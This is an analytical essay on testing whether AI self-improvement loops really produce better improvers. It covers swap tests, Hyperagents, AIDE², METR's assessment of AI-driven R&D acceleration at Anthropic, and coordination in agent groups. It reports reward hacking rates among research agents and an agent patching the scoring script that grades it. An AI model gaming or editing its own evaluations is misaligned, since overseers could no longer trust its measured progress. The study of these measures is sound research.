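Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found an improver gain in a swap test, reported in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. Their system can improve an agent by generating training data, editing its harness or training its model. A scheduler, a language model with written instructions, decides which to do next and how much to spend. After each complete round, called a term, a meta agent reads the record and rewrites the scheduler's instructions. The meta agent never changes.

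One fairly small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, filled all these roles and was also the model being improved. The first term raised its average score on four coding, science and maths benchmarks by 10.9 points. Tan and colleagues then made two copies of the resulting system. The original improver worked on one copy and the rewritten improver on the other, with the same budget and sealed tests. The original improver added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2.

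The 2.3-point advantage is an average over five runs. It appeared on all four benchmarks, which makes it less likely to be an accident of one test. It ranged from 1.6 points on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 3.3 on the AIME maths competition.

However, the meta agent had rewritten the instructions after reading how the first term had gone with this same system. Part of the advantage may therefore be knowledge about this one model, for example that harness edits had helped it more than training. The improver still got better at improving this system, but the gain might not carry over to another. Tan and colleagues could test this by giving both improvers a model that neither had worked on.

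### AIDE²

AIDE², whose acceptance counts turned out to be weak evidence of progress, uses one research agent to rewrite another. The inner agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a script that trains a model, within a fixed dollar budget for each task. It sees only a public score and submits one solution, which the system grades on private data. The outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier inner agents and rewrites the best one so far.

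In the eight-day main run, the outer agent was a production agent that engineers at the company Weco had developed over two years. Because this improver never changed during the run, the results can't be evidence that it got better, however much the inner agent improved.

The run did produce a better inner agent. Srikanth and colleagues compared the original agent, the agents discovered at steps 47 and 85, and Weco's production agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the run.

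| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Runs per task | Best discovered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Optimisation problems from programming contests | 10 | 10 | Step 85 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | 22 | 3 | Step 47 |
| FML-Bench | Research codebases | 18 | 3 | Step 85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Physics-based weather forecasting | 1 | 3 | Step 47 |

Both discovered agents beat the original on all four benchmarks, and the step-85 agent also matched or beat the production agent on each. The weather task is the most interesting because nothing like it had appeared in the self-improvement run. In every run on it, both discovered agents found the same family of changes to the forecasting model's numerical methods, while the original and production agents each found a comparable solution in at most one run out of three. But one task isn't enough to tell how widely the gains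 transfer. The step-85 agent also did worse than the step-47 agent on two of the benchmarks, so the gains did not build steadily.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The agents wrote faster code for graphics processors, and the researchers inserted it into real training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% of 38 cases for the original agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The production agent's rate was also 39%, so the final agent hacked the reward in only about three fewer cases than the production agent.

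One change in the step-85 agent makes the loop's own grades harder to interpret. A scoring script crashed on all of its test cases whenever one failed, and the agent added a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues reasonably see this as a repair, since the script was faulty. But the patch can raise an agent's grade on that task without improving its research, so the held-out benchmarks are safer evidence than the rise in the loop's grade.

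The "ignition test" compared two agents as improvers. The agent discovered at step 47 served as the outer agent in three runs of 50 steps, and the production agent did so in another three. In all six runs, the outer agent began by rewriting the same inner agent, also from step 47. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the discovered agent as the outer agent and 0.782 with the production agent.

This is a proper swap test, but its result is inconclusive. Each side had only three runs, and the runs varied too much to reveal a modest difference in either direction. The discovered agent seemed to get close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but Srikanth and colleagues don't treat this as established either. They also judged the runs by the same grade that the loop used for selection. That grade is probably too high, by about the same amount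 on both sides.

The production agent was also hard to match, so a tie wouldn't show that 47 steps of rewriting had failed to make the discovered agent a better improver. Testing that would require running the original inner agent as the outer agent.

### Hyperagents and the frozen meta agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves one part of its improver fixed. This step, written by people, analyses past results and generates an instruction about what to change next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this part editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. People still fixed the rules for choosing parent agents and evaluating agents.

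The researchers ran each method five times, for 100 rounds per run, on paper review and robotics at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated robot's behaviour during training. The loop trained on rewards for walking forward, while the held-out test required a reward for raising the robot's torso as high as possible. The table gives the median test scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

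| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
| Meta agent frozen | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instruction step adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |

With only five runs, this kind of interval effectively spans the worst run to the best. Every run of the full system therefore beat every run with a frozen meta agent in both domains, so letting the meta agent change clearly helped.

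But the size of the benefit in paper review is misleading, because the initial agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the zero reflects a faulty interface rather than a complete inability to review papers. Even the best run with a frozen meta agent scored only 0.130, when coin tosses reported in the right format would score about 0.5, so those runs had mostly failed to learn how to give valid answers. Much of the gap between 0.710 and zero may come from one formatting problem that a changing meta agent solved and a frozen one didn't.

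The evaluation rules magnified the effect of such failures. An agent that failed a short preliminary test in either domain got zero on its remaining training tasks in both, so bad formatting in paper review could hide progress in robotics. The robotics scores are the better evidence because the initial agent sometimes produced a working reward function. The full system gained about 0.31 in robotics, and the frozen version gained about 0.15.

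The hyperagents had higher medians than the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine in both domains, but the differences were not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues describe the two systems' gains on the Polyglot programming exercises as comparable. An editable improver did about as well as one that people had tailored to each job, which is useful when people don't have time to do the tailoring.

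### Moving the meta agent to a new task

A frozen-improver run can't show that the later meta agents were better from a common start, so Zhang and colleagues introduced a second measure, improvement@k or imp@k. A meta agent gets k rounds to produce better versions of a task agent and can't change during the test. The measure is

imp@k = test score of the best agent produced − test score of the starting agent

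where validation tasks, separate from the test, determine which agent counts as the best. They used k = 50 and a new job, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems.

The initial hyperagent had a median imp@50 of 0.0, while hyperagents from the earlier runs on paper review and robotics had a median of 0.630. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0.0 when Zhang and colleagues transferred them in the same way, so earlier training on other tasks was not enough by itself to raise the score.

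Chen and colleagues did not count this as a swap test, because the transferred hyperagents brought their task agents with them. All the starting agents scored about zero on maths grading but, as with systems A and B, they could still have differed in how easy they were to improve. For instance, a task agent that had already learned to report decisions on papers might need only a small change to report grades.

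The version of the paper from 3 November 2026 answers this objection with an ablation that moves each component separately.

| Median imp@50 | Initial task agent | Transferred task agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial meta agent | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.100 (0.0 to 0.560) |
| Transferred meta agent | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) | 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630) |

All four cells contain measurements. The left column is a true swap test because both meta agents started from the same task agent and ran for 50 rounds. The worst run with the transferred meta agent beat the best run with the initial one by a wide margin. If the two meta agents were equally good, all five runs with the transferred one would beat all five with the initial one less than 1% of the time. The transferred task agent helped in at least one run, where the gain reached 0.560, but the meta agent accounts for nearly all of the typical benefit.

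Zhang and colleagues attribute it to tools the meta agents had built for themselves. One agent wrote code to track scores across generations and report whether they were improving. Another kept notes on why changes had failed. For example, one correction had made the paper reviewer accept almost everything. These tools could plausibly help with many kinds of work, but nobody removed them one at a time to check.

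I wouldn't read 0.620 as a general measure of how much the meta agent had improved. The maths grader also began at zero because it didn't use the right output format, and a meta agent that had dealt with that problem in paper review might simply have fixed it first. That would be a real but narrow improvement in the meta agent. A swap test starting from a task agent that already gave valid answers would be more informative. Zhang and colleagues did start one run from ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed maths grader, and the transferred meta agent raised its test score from 0.670 to 0.700. But without a matching run by the initial meta agent, we can't tell whether the transfer helped.

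The advantage also seems to fade when both groups have more time and can keep rewriting their meta agents. After 200 rounds, hyperagents that started with the transferred meta agent had a median of 0.640, and those that started from scratch had 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### How often studies run these tests

Chen and colleagues designed their survey of 90 studies as a census. They started with the 173 papers mentioned at the start and excluded surveys, pure theory and other papers that didn't run and evaluate an improvement loop. Of the remaining 114, 24 used the idea of recursive self-improvement only as motivation, and the other 90 made up the survey. They recorded 30 items for each study, such as what it claimed and which controls it reported.

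A language model did the first round of coding, and a person then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the model's answers. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answers were whose, and sided with the person in 174 of them. Because the model had been wrong on about one item in five, the table includes the rates for the 29 sampled studies that stayed in the census, seven of which used the phrase only as motivation.

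| Control | All 90 studies | 29 studies checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Audit on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% |
| Equal-budget baseline | 37% | 34% |
| Null control | 19% | 28% |
| At least two audited reruns of the loop | 22% | 14% |

The model probably judged held-out tasks too leniently and null controls too strictly. Even allowing for these errors, most studies tested the final product more carefully than the process that made it.

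For claims about the improver, Chen and colleagues used a separate human coder, who didn't see the earlier codes. The two sets of codes agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases. Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed a better improver:

| Comparison reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Swap test with equal budgets | 4 |
| Swap test without a stated equal budget | 3 |
| Frozen-improver run | 7 |
| Some other comparison, such as freezing the evaluator | 9 |
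| None | 3 |

Twenty-three of the 26 made some comparison, but only four ran the test that matches the claim. The new process did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons, and the exception, STOP, had mixed results. Researchers' reluctance to publish unfavourable comparisons is probably part of the reason for so many positive results.

The four matched swap tests come from STOP, MetaRSI, MASS and a drawing agent named Sivia. MASS's swap test deserves less weight because its judges reported gains while its scores on executable tests stayed flat. AIDE² also ran a matched swap test but isn't among the 26, because its developers don't claim to have found a better improver. Hyperagents fell outside the search.

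These rates describe what papers report. Some researchers may have run controls they didn't report, and others study self-improvement without using the phrase. Chen and colleagues also coded 20 well-known papers, nearly all from outside the search, to see whether the pattern differed. Eight of these papers claimed a better improver, and only STOP ran a matched swap test.

### What compounding would require

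Because compounding concerns growth in the improver gains, a single swap test can't establish it. The minimum is three improvers from successive stages of a run, all tested from the same starting system with the same budget. In the earlier example, where the improvers added 6, 9 and 14 points, the growth is 2 points:

growth = (14 − 9) − (9 − 6) = 14 − 2 × 9 + 6 = 2

This is much harder to measure than one improver gain because the noise in all three averages adds up, and the middle one counts twice. With R runs for each improver,

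standard error of the growth = σ_run × √(6/R)

If runs vary by 4 points, you need about 190 runs with each improver to have an 80% chance of detecting 2 points of growth. If they vary by only 1 point, you need 12. Making the loop more consistent would therefore save far more money than refining the statistics.

Tan and colleagues describe MetaRSI's results over five terms as compounding. The version with a changing improver gained 26.2 points in total, compared with 20.7 for the version with the original improver frozen, and its lead grew in every term. But between the second term and the fifth, the gain per term fell from 7.2 to 1.4 points with the changing improver and from 4.9 to 0.7 with the frozen one. The changing improver's advantage per term shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7 but grew as a ratio, from about 1.5 to 2, so whether the results compounded depends on which quantity is supposed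 to compound. After the second term, the two improvers were also working on different systems, and further gains may have been harder to find on the changing improver's better system. We therefore can't tell from the later terms whether the gain from changing the improver was growing.

They use the same word for six frontier models that improved their own harnesses over three terms. The gains accumulated but shrank each term, averaging 7.3, 2.8 and then 1.2 points.

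A proper test would state in advance which quantity should grow, over how many rounds and at what total cost. It would also use several starting agents, since an advanced improver's strengths might appear only on an advanced agent. Of the systems in the census, RSIFlow came closest to this design. RSIFlow applied the improvers from rounds 0 to 4 to the same starting agent, but didn't state that the budgets were equal.

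## Separating the system's work from human work

A swap test can show that a later improver is better than an earlier one, but not whether the system or a person improved it. If an engineer had rewritten the improver's prompt on night 12, the bug-fixing company's swap test would give the same result as if the loop had made the same change. A tester therefore also needs to know what people did before, during and after the run.

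### AM and EURISKO

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, presented AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. It started with about 115 concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for what to try next and what counts as interesting. AM kept a list of possible tasks, carried out the most promising one and added any resulting concepts and tasks. Lenat reported that it arrived at the natural numbers and the primes, and then at two well-known conjectures, which it couldn't prove: that every number has a unique prime factorisation, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

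Lenat described AM's control structure as just picking the top task and doing it. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, compared the published description with the program and found that they didn't match. Lenat had written some of the supposedly separate rules into the program's control code. The published English versions of the rules also used phrases such as "structurally similar" without defining them, so procedures that readers never saw could have done a good part of the work behind a discovery. One rule raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned, so a mathematician who showed an interest in primes would have steered AM towards them.

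In their reply, *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attributed much of AM's success to its programming language, Lisp. AM stored the definitions of its concepts as short Lisp programs and made new concepts by editing them. For example, two lists are equal if their first elements match and the rest of the lists are equal too. If an edit deletes the check on the first elements, the program tests only whether both lists end at the same time, meaning they have the same length, which leads easily to the idea of number. Small edits to short Lisp programs often produce something a mathematician recognises, but they seldom do once the definitions get long, and AM stopped producing good concepts as it moved further from its starting ones.

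The reply explains AM better than the original account did, but it shifts credit from the heuristics to the person who chose Lisp. A null control could have measured how much the heuristics contributed. Lenat could have made random edits to the same starting definitions, without the heuristics, and asked a mathematician to label the results alongside AM's output without knowing which was which. If random edits had produced as many recognisable concepts per thousand tries as AM did, the heuristics would have added nothing.

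EURISKO, AM's successor, could also edit its heuristics. These were longer programs that small edits usually broke, so Lenat designed a new language that split each rule into many small named parts. Again, a person had made the search much easier before it began. EURISKO's best-known success was designing a fleet that won a national war-game tournament in 1981. Lenat, who had weeded its results every morning, credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. His estimate was unusually candid, but it was a guess. He could have measured the effect of his morning reviews by also running EURISKO without them.

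### Records and controls for human help

| What people may supply | Record | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A starting design that already contains the solution | The full initial code, prompts and tools | The same loop from a plainer start |
| A well-chosen problem | A dated list of the problems they considered | Problems chosen by someone outside the project |
| Repairs and hints during the run | An intervention log | A run without them |
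| A favourable selection of results | A list of every run they started | Results from all the runs |
| A stronger underlying model | The model version in each round | A fixed model |

An intervention log should record when somebody stepped in, what they had seen, what they changed and why. A count of interventions is nearly useless without these details, because restarting a crashed machine fifty times contributes no ideas, while one message telling the improver that the agent has been running the wrong tests could help more than a week of the improver's own edits.

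To measure what a hint was worth, the company can save the whole state of the loop just before it and continue two copies, one with the hint and one without. Then

contribution of the hint = audit score with it − audit score without it

If the copy with the hint ends at 52% and the copy without it ends at 45%, the hint accounts for 7 of the 12 points the agent gained. Each copy needs to be run several times. The result also depends on how long the runs last, because the loop might have found the same fault without the hint a week later.

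A model upgrade is easier to separate. Suppose the company replaced the agent's underlying model on night 10 because a better one had come out. It can audit both harnesses with both models:

| | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 40% | 49% |
| Final harness | 42% | 52% |

Switching to the new model alone raises the original agent's score to 49%. The loop's edits add only 2 points with the old model and 3 with the new one, although the company's chart would show a rise of 12 points.

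A laboratory that claims its models help build their successors has to show how much slower the work would have been with an older model, or with none. A fixed model is the wrong control for this claim, because a better model is what the process is supposed to produce.

### Research agents and human ideas

Two studies from Anthropic gave agents a research problem and compared them with people. In the earlier one, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the performance gap recovered:

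gap recovered = (method's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

A method that does as well as training on correct labels scores 1. Anthropic reports that nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents outperform human researchers.

People contributed a great deal by choosing a problem that a program could score. Progress depends on repeated tests that use few resources, and most research questions have no number that measures how close you are to an answer. The company's chart also measures each agent's progress from a baseline that people had tuned. If the agents could read the human method, running them without access to it would show how much they needed it.

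The later study, from August 2026, is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Methods were scored by how much of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score they closed. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. If a model started out honest in 60% of cases, the agents' method would raise that to 94% and the human one to 68%.

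The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, on benchmarks that the agents had not optimised for, and on Petri, a tool that simulates hostile multi-turn conversations. Overfitting to the target benchmarks therefore does not fully explain the methods' success. But these tests do not show who deserves the credit for the methods. As in the earlier study, people had picked failures that public benchmarks could already measure.

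The gap between 85% and 20% could come from better ideas or from more testing. Anthropic attributes the agents' result to iterative testing, and a rough human idea might also improve a lot after fifty rounds of adjustment. Three runs with equal budgets would separate the two:

1. The agents start with no human proposals.
2. The agents start with the human proposals and refine them.
3. The loop tunes the human proposals but may not replace them with new ideas.

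If all three end near 85%, the testing produced most of the result and the source of the ideas hardly matters. If the third stays near 20%, the agents' ideas were better. If the second does much better than the first, people were still supplying something the agents lacked.

### What the companies count

Companies also publish figures, which they compile themselves, on AI's role in their research as a whole. In a July 2026 analysis, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic has also reported that Claude accounts for about 80% of its merged code and leads 26% of its model research and development. In November, OpenAI reported how often its agents finish research tasks without help in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*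 (OpenAI, 2026).

| Figure | What it counts | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's merged code | Accepted code, by author | What people would have written without Claude |
| Eight times as much merged code per day | Volume of accepted code | The research that came out of it, then and now |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development | Work that Claude leads under human supervision | The same kind of work with people in the lead |
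| OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March | Tasks that researchers handed over | The March and October agents on the same tasks |

Without Claude, Anthropic would still have more than a fifth of its code, because people would write some of Claude's 80% themselves. If the 80% share and the eightfold increase in code describe the same period, people are still writing 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times as much code as before. That would be odd for people who have handed over most of their coding, so the two figures may measure slightly different things.

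Code volume is also a poor measure of how much research gets done. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs a fixed amount of coding and of other work. If coding took no time, they could finish at most twice as many projects and would write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that each project now uses more code, or that much of the code is padding. Kwa assumes that today's lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, and concludes from standard economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's conclusion depends mostly on that assumption, and the studies of programmers whose coding activity rose much faster than their releases are a reason to doubt it.

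"Leading" a piece of work is harder to define than writing a line of code. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and METR judged that AI could not yet make the most significant contributions to model training on its own. Both statements are consistent with the 26% figure if Claude mostly leads the less critical work. Without a breakdown by importance, extrapolations are shaky, including Benjamin Todd's that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

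OpenAI's figures, some of them unflattering, come closest to measuring what agents can do alone. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and they learn which kinds agents do well. If these were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with no change in the agents. A change in the mix could also hide progress if researchers gave better agents harder work. To keep the mix constant, OpenAI could save a random sample of the March tasks and give them to each new agent, with graders who don't know which agent did the work.

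### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the Berkeley nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that speedup is due to AI. METR had much more access to the company than outsiders usually get. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, including results for unreleased models.

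For the first estimate, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model. It compared how fast the score had grown before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth per year since October 2025 / growth per year before

METR's result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which means Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company hasn't released.

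The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays METR's two possible reasons for this lower figure: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

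The ratio also depends heavily on the earlier rate, which METR says may have been unusually low. If the index grew by 10 points a year before and 19 since, growth sped up by a factor of 1.9. If a more typical earlier rate was 13 points, the factor is only about 1.5. However, METR also notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

### How much of it was AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. The pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate. If the contributions of AI and other factors add up, AI supplied 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would still have been going about 1.2 times as fast as before.

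This figure is a judgement and is much less certain than the 1.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, but human research remains a possible explanation. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that reasoning models had driven the acceleration in three of four measures of AI capabilities. A new way of training models can speed up progress for a year even if people invented it without AI's help. Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that most of METR's reasons for crediting AI with so much are not public. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

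Cotra instead works out how much faster researchers would have to be for AI to double the pace. Suppose that training compute and better methods each supplied half of the old rate of progress. Compute is still growing at its old rate, so methods have to supply 1.5 units instead of 0.5, which is three times as much. Finding methods takes both labour and computing for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

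pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, tripling the pace of progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match to her range.

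The match only weakly supports METR's 80%. The calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't show that AI did. METR also treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers. In a May review, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

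The estimated speed-up depends heavily on the productivity figure. With Cotra's formula, an even split between compute and methods, and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, 12 times the labour makes progress 2.2 times as fast. Four times the labour makes it 1.5 times as fast, and 1.55 times the labour makes it only 1.1 times as fast. The labour figures of 4 and 1.55 come from a dispute over Mythos, an earlier Anthropic model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted the fourfold gain and suggested 1.55 instead, with low confidence. The polls concern a stronger model, so they and the 1.55 estimate could both be roughly right for their time, but we can't tell from self-reports alone.

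Anthropic could narrow this down by randomly assigning research tasks to be done with either its current model or one from a year ago, then comparing how long the tasks take and how good the results are. METR ran a similar trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. AI tools are far better now, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant, because the interviews and polls both rely on self-reports. Even a good trial would only measure individual tasks, so METR would still need a model like Cotra's to estimate the pace of the whole company.

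### What outsiders can check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion on that question.

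Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument for withholding training methods, but it is less convincing for summary figures, such as the number of runs behind an estimate or how far METR's different indicators disagreed. Some summaries may still reveal more than an outsider would expect.

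The companies can also reasonably argue that nobody else could produce better figures. The fastest recent progress is in models the public can't use, so an outsider who measured only released models would have missed part of the acceleration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes the related point that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside the laboratories. The public would know much less without the companies' figures, though neither argument shows that the figures are correct.

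Critics can point to a case where a company's public assessment of itself differed from its private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

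Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to the difference between 1.97 and 2, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public data can't settle whether the pace has doubled, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the decision depends on who reads the private data and how they interpret it.

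The company has incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may like fast progress, but regulators may respond to it with restrictions. METR found that the public August report had understated the acceleration, so readers can't correct for bias by lowering every company figure.

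A second outside team could repeat the estimates from the same private data, under the same confidentiality terms, before seeing METR's answer. Agreement between the teams would be evidence that the conclusions don't depend on one group's judgement, though both teams would be relying on data that Anthropic selected and supplied. METR's staff disagreed about how to read the evidence, so a second team might well reach a different figure for AI's share.

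## Separating learned coordination from scripts in agent groups

People do most of their work on a group of agents before the run starts, when they write the prompts and the program that schedules the agents. A log of interventions during the run doesn't include this earlier work. If the bug-fixing company's agents never collide, an engineer may have written instructions that prevent collisions.

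A claim of learned coordination has to show four things:

1. The agents' behaviour changed with experience.
2. The agents carry the change in their model weights or their memory.
3. The behaviour responds to what their partners do.
4. No prompt or controlling program dictated it.

An agent can easily meet some of these conditions without the others. For example, an agent that gets faster at repairing bugs has changed with experience without coordinating with anyone. If an agent has a standing instruction to skip any bug that another agent has claimed, it responds to its partners but has learned nothing.

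### Four agents and 40 bugs

Here is an invented example with four agents. Every morning they all receive the same list of 40 bugs, and each repairs ten. Nobody assigns the bugs, but the prompt tells the agents to avoid duplicating each other's work. They can send messages and keep notes from one day to the next, while their language model stays the same. The company measures

duplicated work = (40 − number of different bugs repaired) / 40

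If every agent picked its ten bugs at random, the chance that all four would skip a given bug would be (3/4)^4, or about 32%. They would repair about 27 different bugs, and about 32% of their repairs would be duplicates.

Duplicates make up 26% of the work on day 1 and 5% on day 20. The company then saves the state of the whole group, makes many copies of it and changes one thing in each set of copies. It needs many copies because a single duplicated bug moves the daily figure by 2.5 percentage points.

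| Change to the day-20 group | Duplicated work |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| No instruction to avoid duplicates | 8% |
| Notes frozen: agents can read them but not add to them | 5% |
| Notes wiped | 26% |
| Messages blocked | 7% |
| Each agent placed with three strangers | 30% |
| One agent forced to work on a colleague's bugs | 29% on the first day, 6% on the fifth |

Wiping the notes is the only change that returns the original group to where it started, so the notes hold most of the coordination. In this example, each agent has written down which quarter of the list it takes.

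### What each intervention isolates

The first step is to read every prompt, schedule and line of controlling code to see what people wrote. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the harness switches agents between browsing the web and reviewing each other's work. It replaces an agent's profile, tools and system prompt at each assignment, and it turns idle agents into reviewers. Someone who saw only the agents' behaviour could think they had worked out this flexible division of labour themselves. A reader can still miss a script outside the prompts, such as a tool description or the order of a list. They can also overestimate the importance of an instruction that has no effect.

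Testers can measure that effect by removing roles and instructions. Without the instruction to avoid duplicates, duplicates rise only from 5% to 8%, so the group hardly needs the instruction now. It may have needed it earlier, which the company can check by starting a new group that never gets the instruction. If that group still has 20% duplicates after 20 days, the instruction helped the first group learn. Deleting a whole prompt can also remove unrelated instructions, such as how to submit a repair, so the tester should delete only the part about coordination.

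If the company freezes the notes starting on the first day and duplicates stay at 26%, the agents needed experience to improve, and the fall to 5% didn't come from easier lists. Freezing the notes on day 20 tests whether the agents have to keep learning to stay coordinated. In this example, they don't. Wiping the notes on day 20 shows whether the coordination is stored in them. For agents that learn by training, the equivalent of wiping the notes is restoring the weights from an earlier stage.

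Wiping the agents' notes can make coordination look more important than it is if the notes also contain technical knowledge. The company should therefore check that each agent, working alone, still repairs bugs as well as before, or delete only the notes about colleagues. A wipe can also understate what the agents learned if they left traces elsewhere, such as code comments naming who maintains each file.

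Blocking messages shows whether the group needs them now. The rise from 5% to 7% is small because the agents have already settled who does what, but they may have needed messages to reach that agreement. Blocking can also cause failures unrelated to coordination, for instance if an agent keeps waiting for a reply. Scrambling avoids this by giving the agents real messages from a different day, so the number and timing stay the same but the content no longer matches the situation. Neither method stops agents from coordinating by looking at each other's finished work.

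Replacing partners with strangers separates a skill an agent can use with anyone from a convention that works only in its own group. In the example, the strangers come from other groups that had the same 20 days of practice, and each agent keeps to the quarter it took in its old group. This produces 30% duplicates, which is worse than having no notes. The agents had still learned something, but it was an arrangement that other groups don't share. Success with strangers would be harder to interpret, because the agents might have learned a general skill, might all have the same script or might share habits from their training data.

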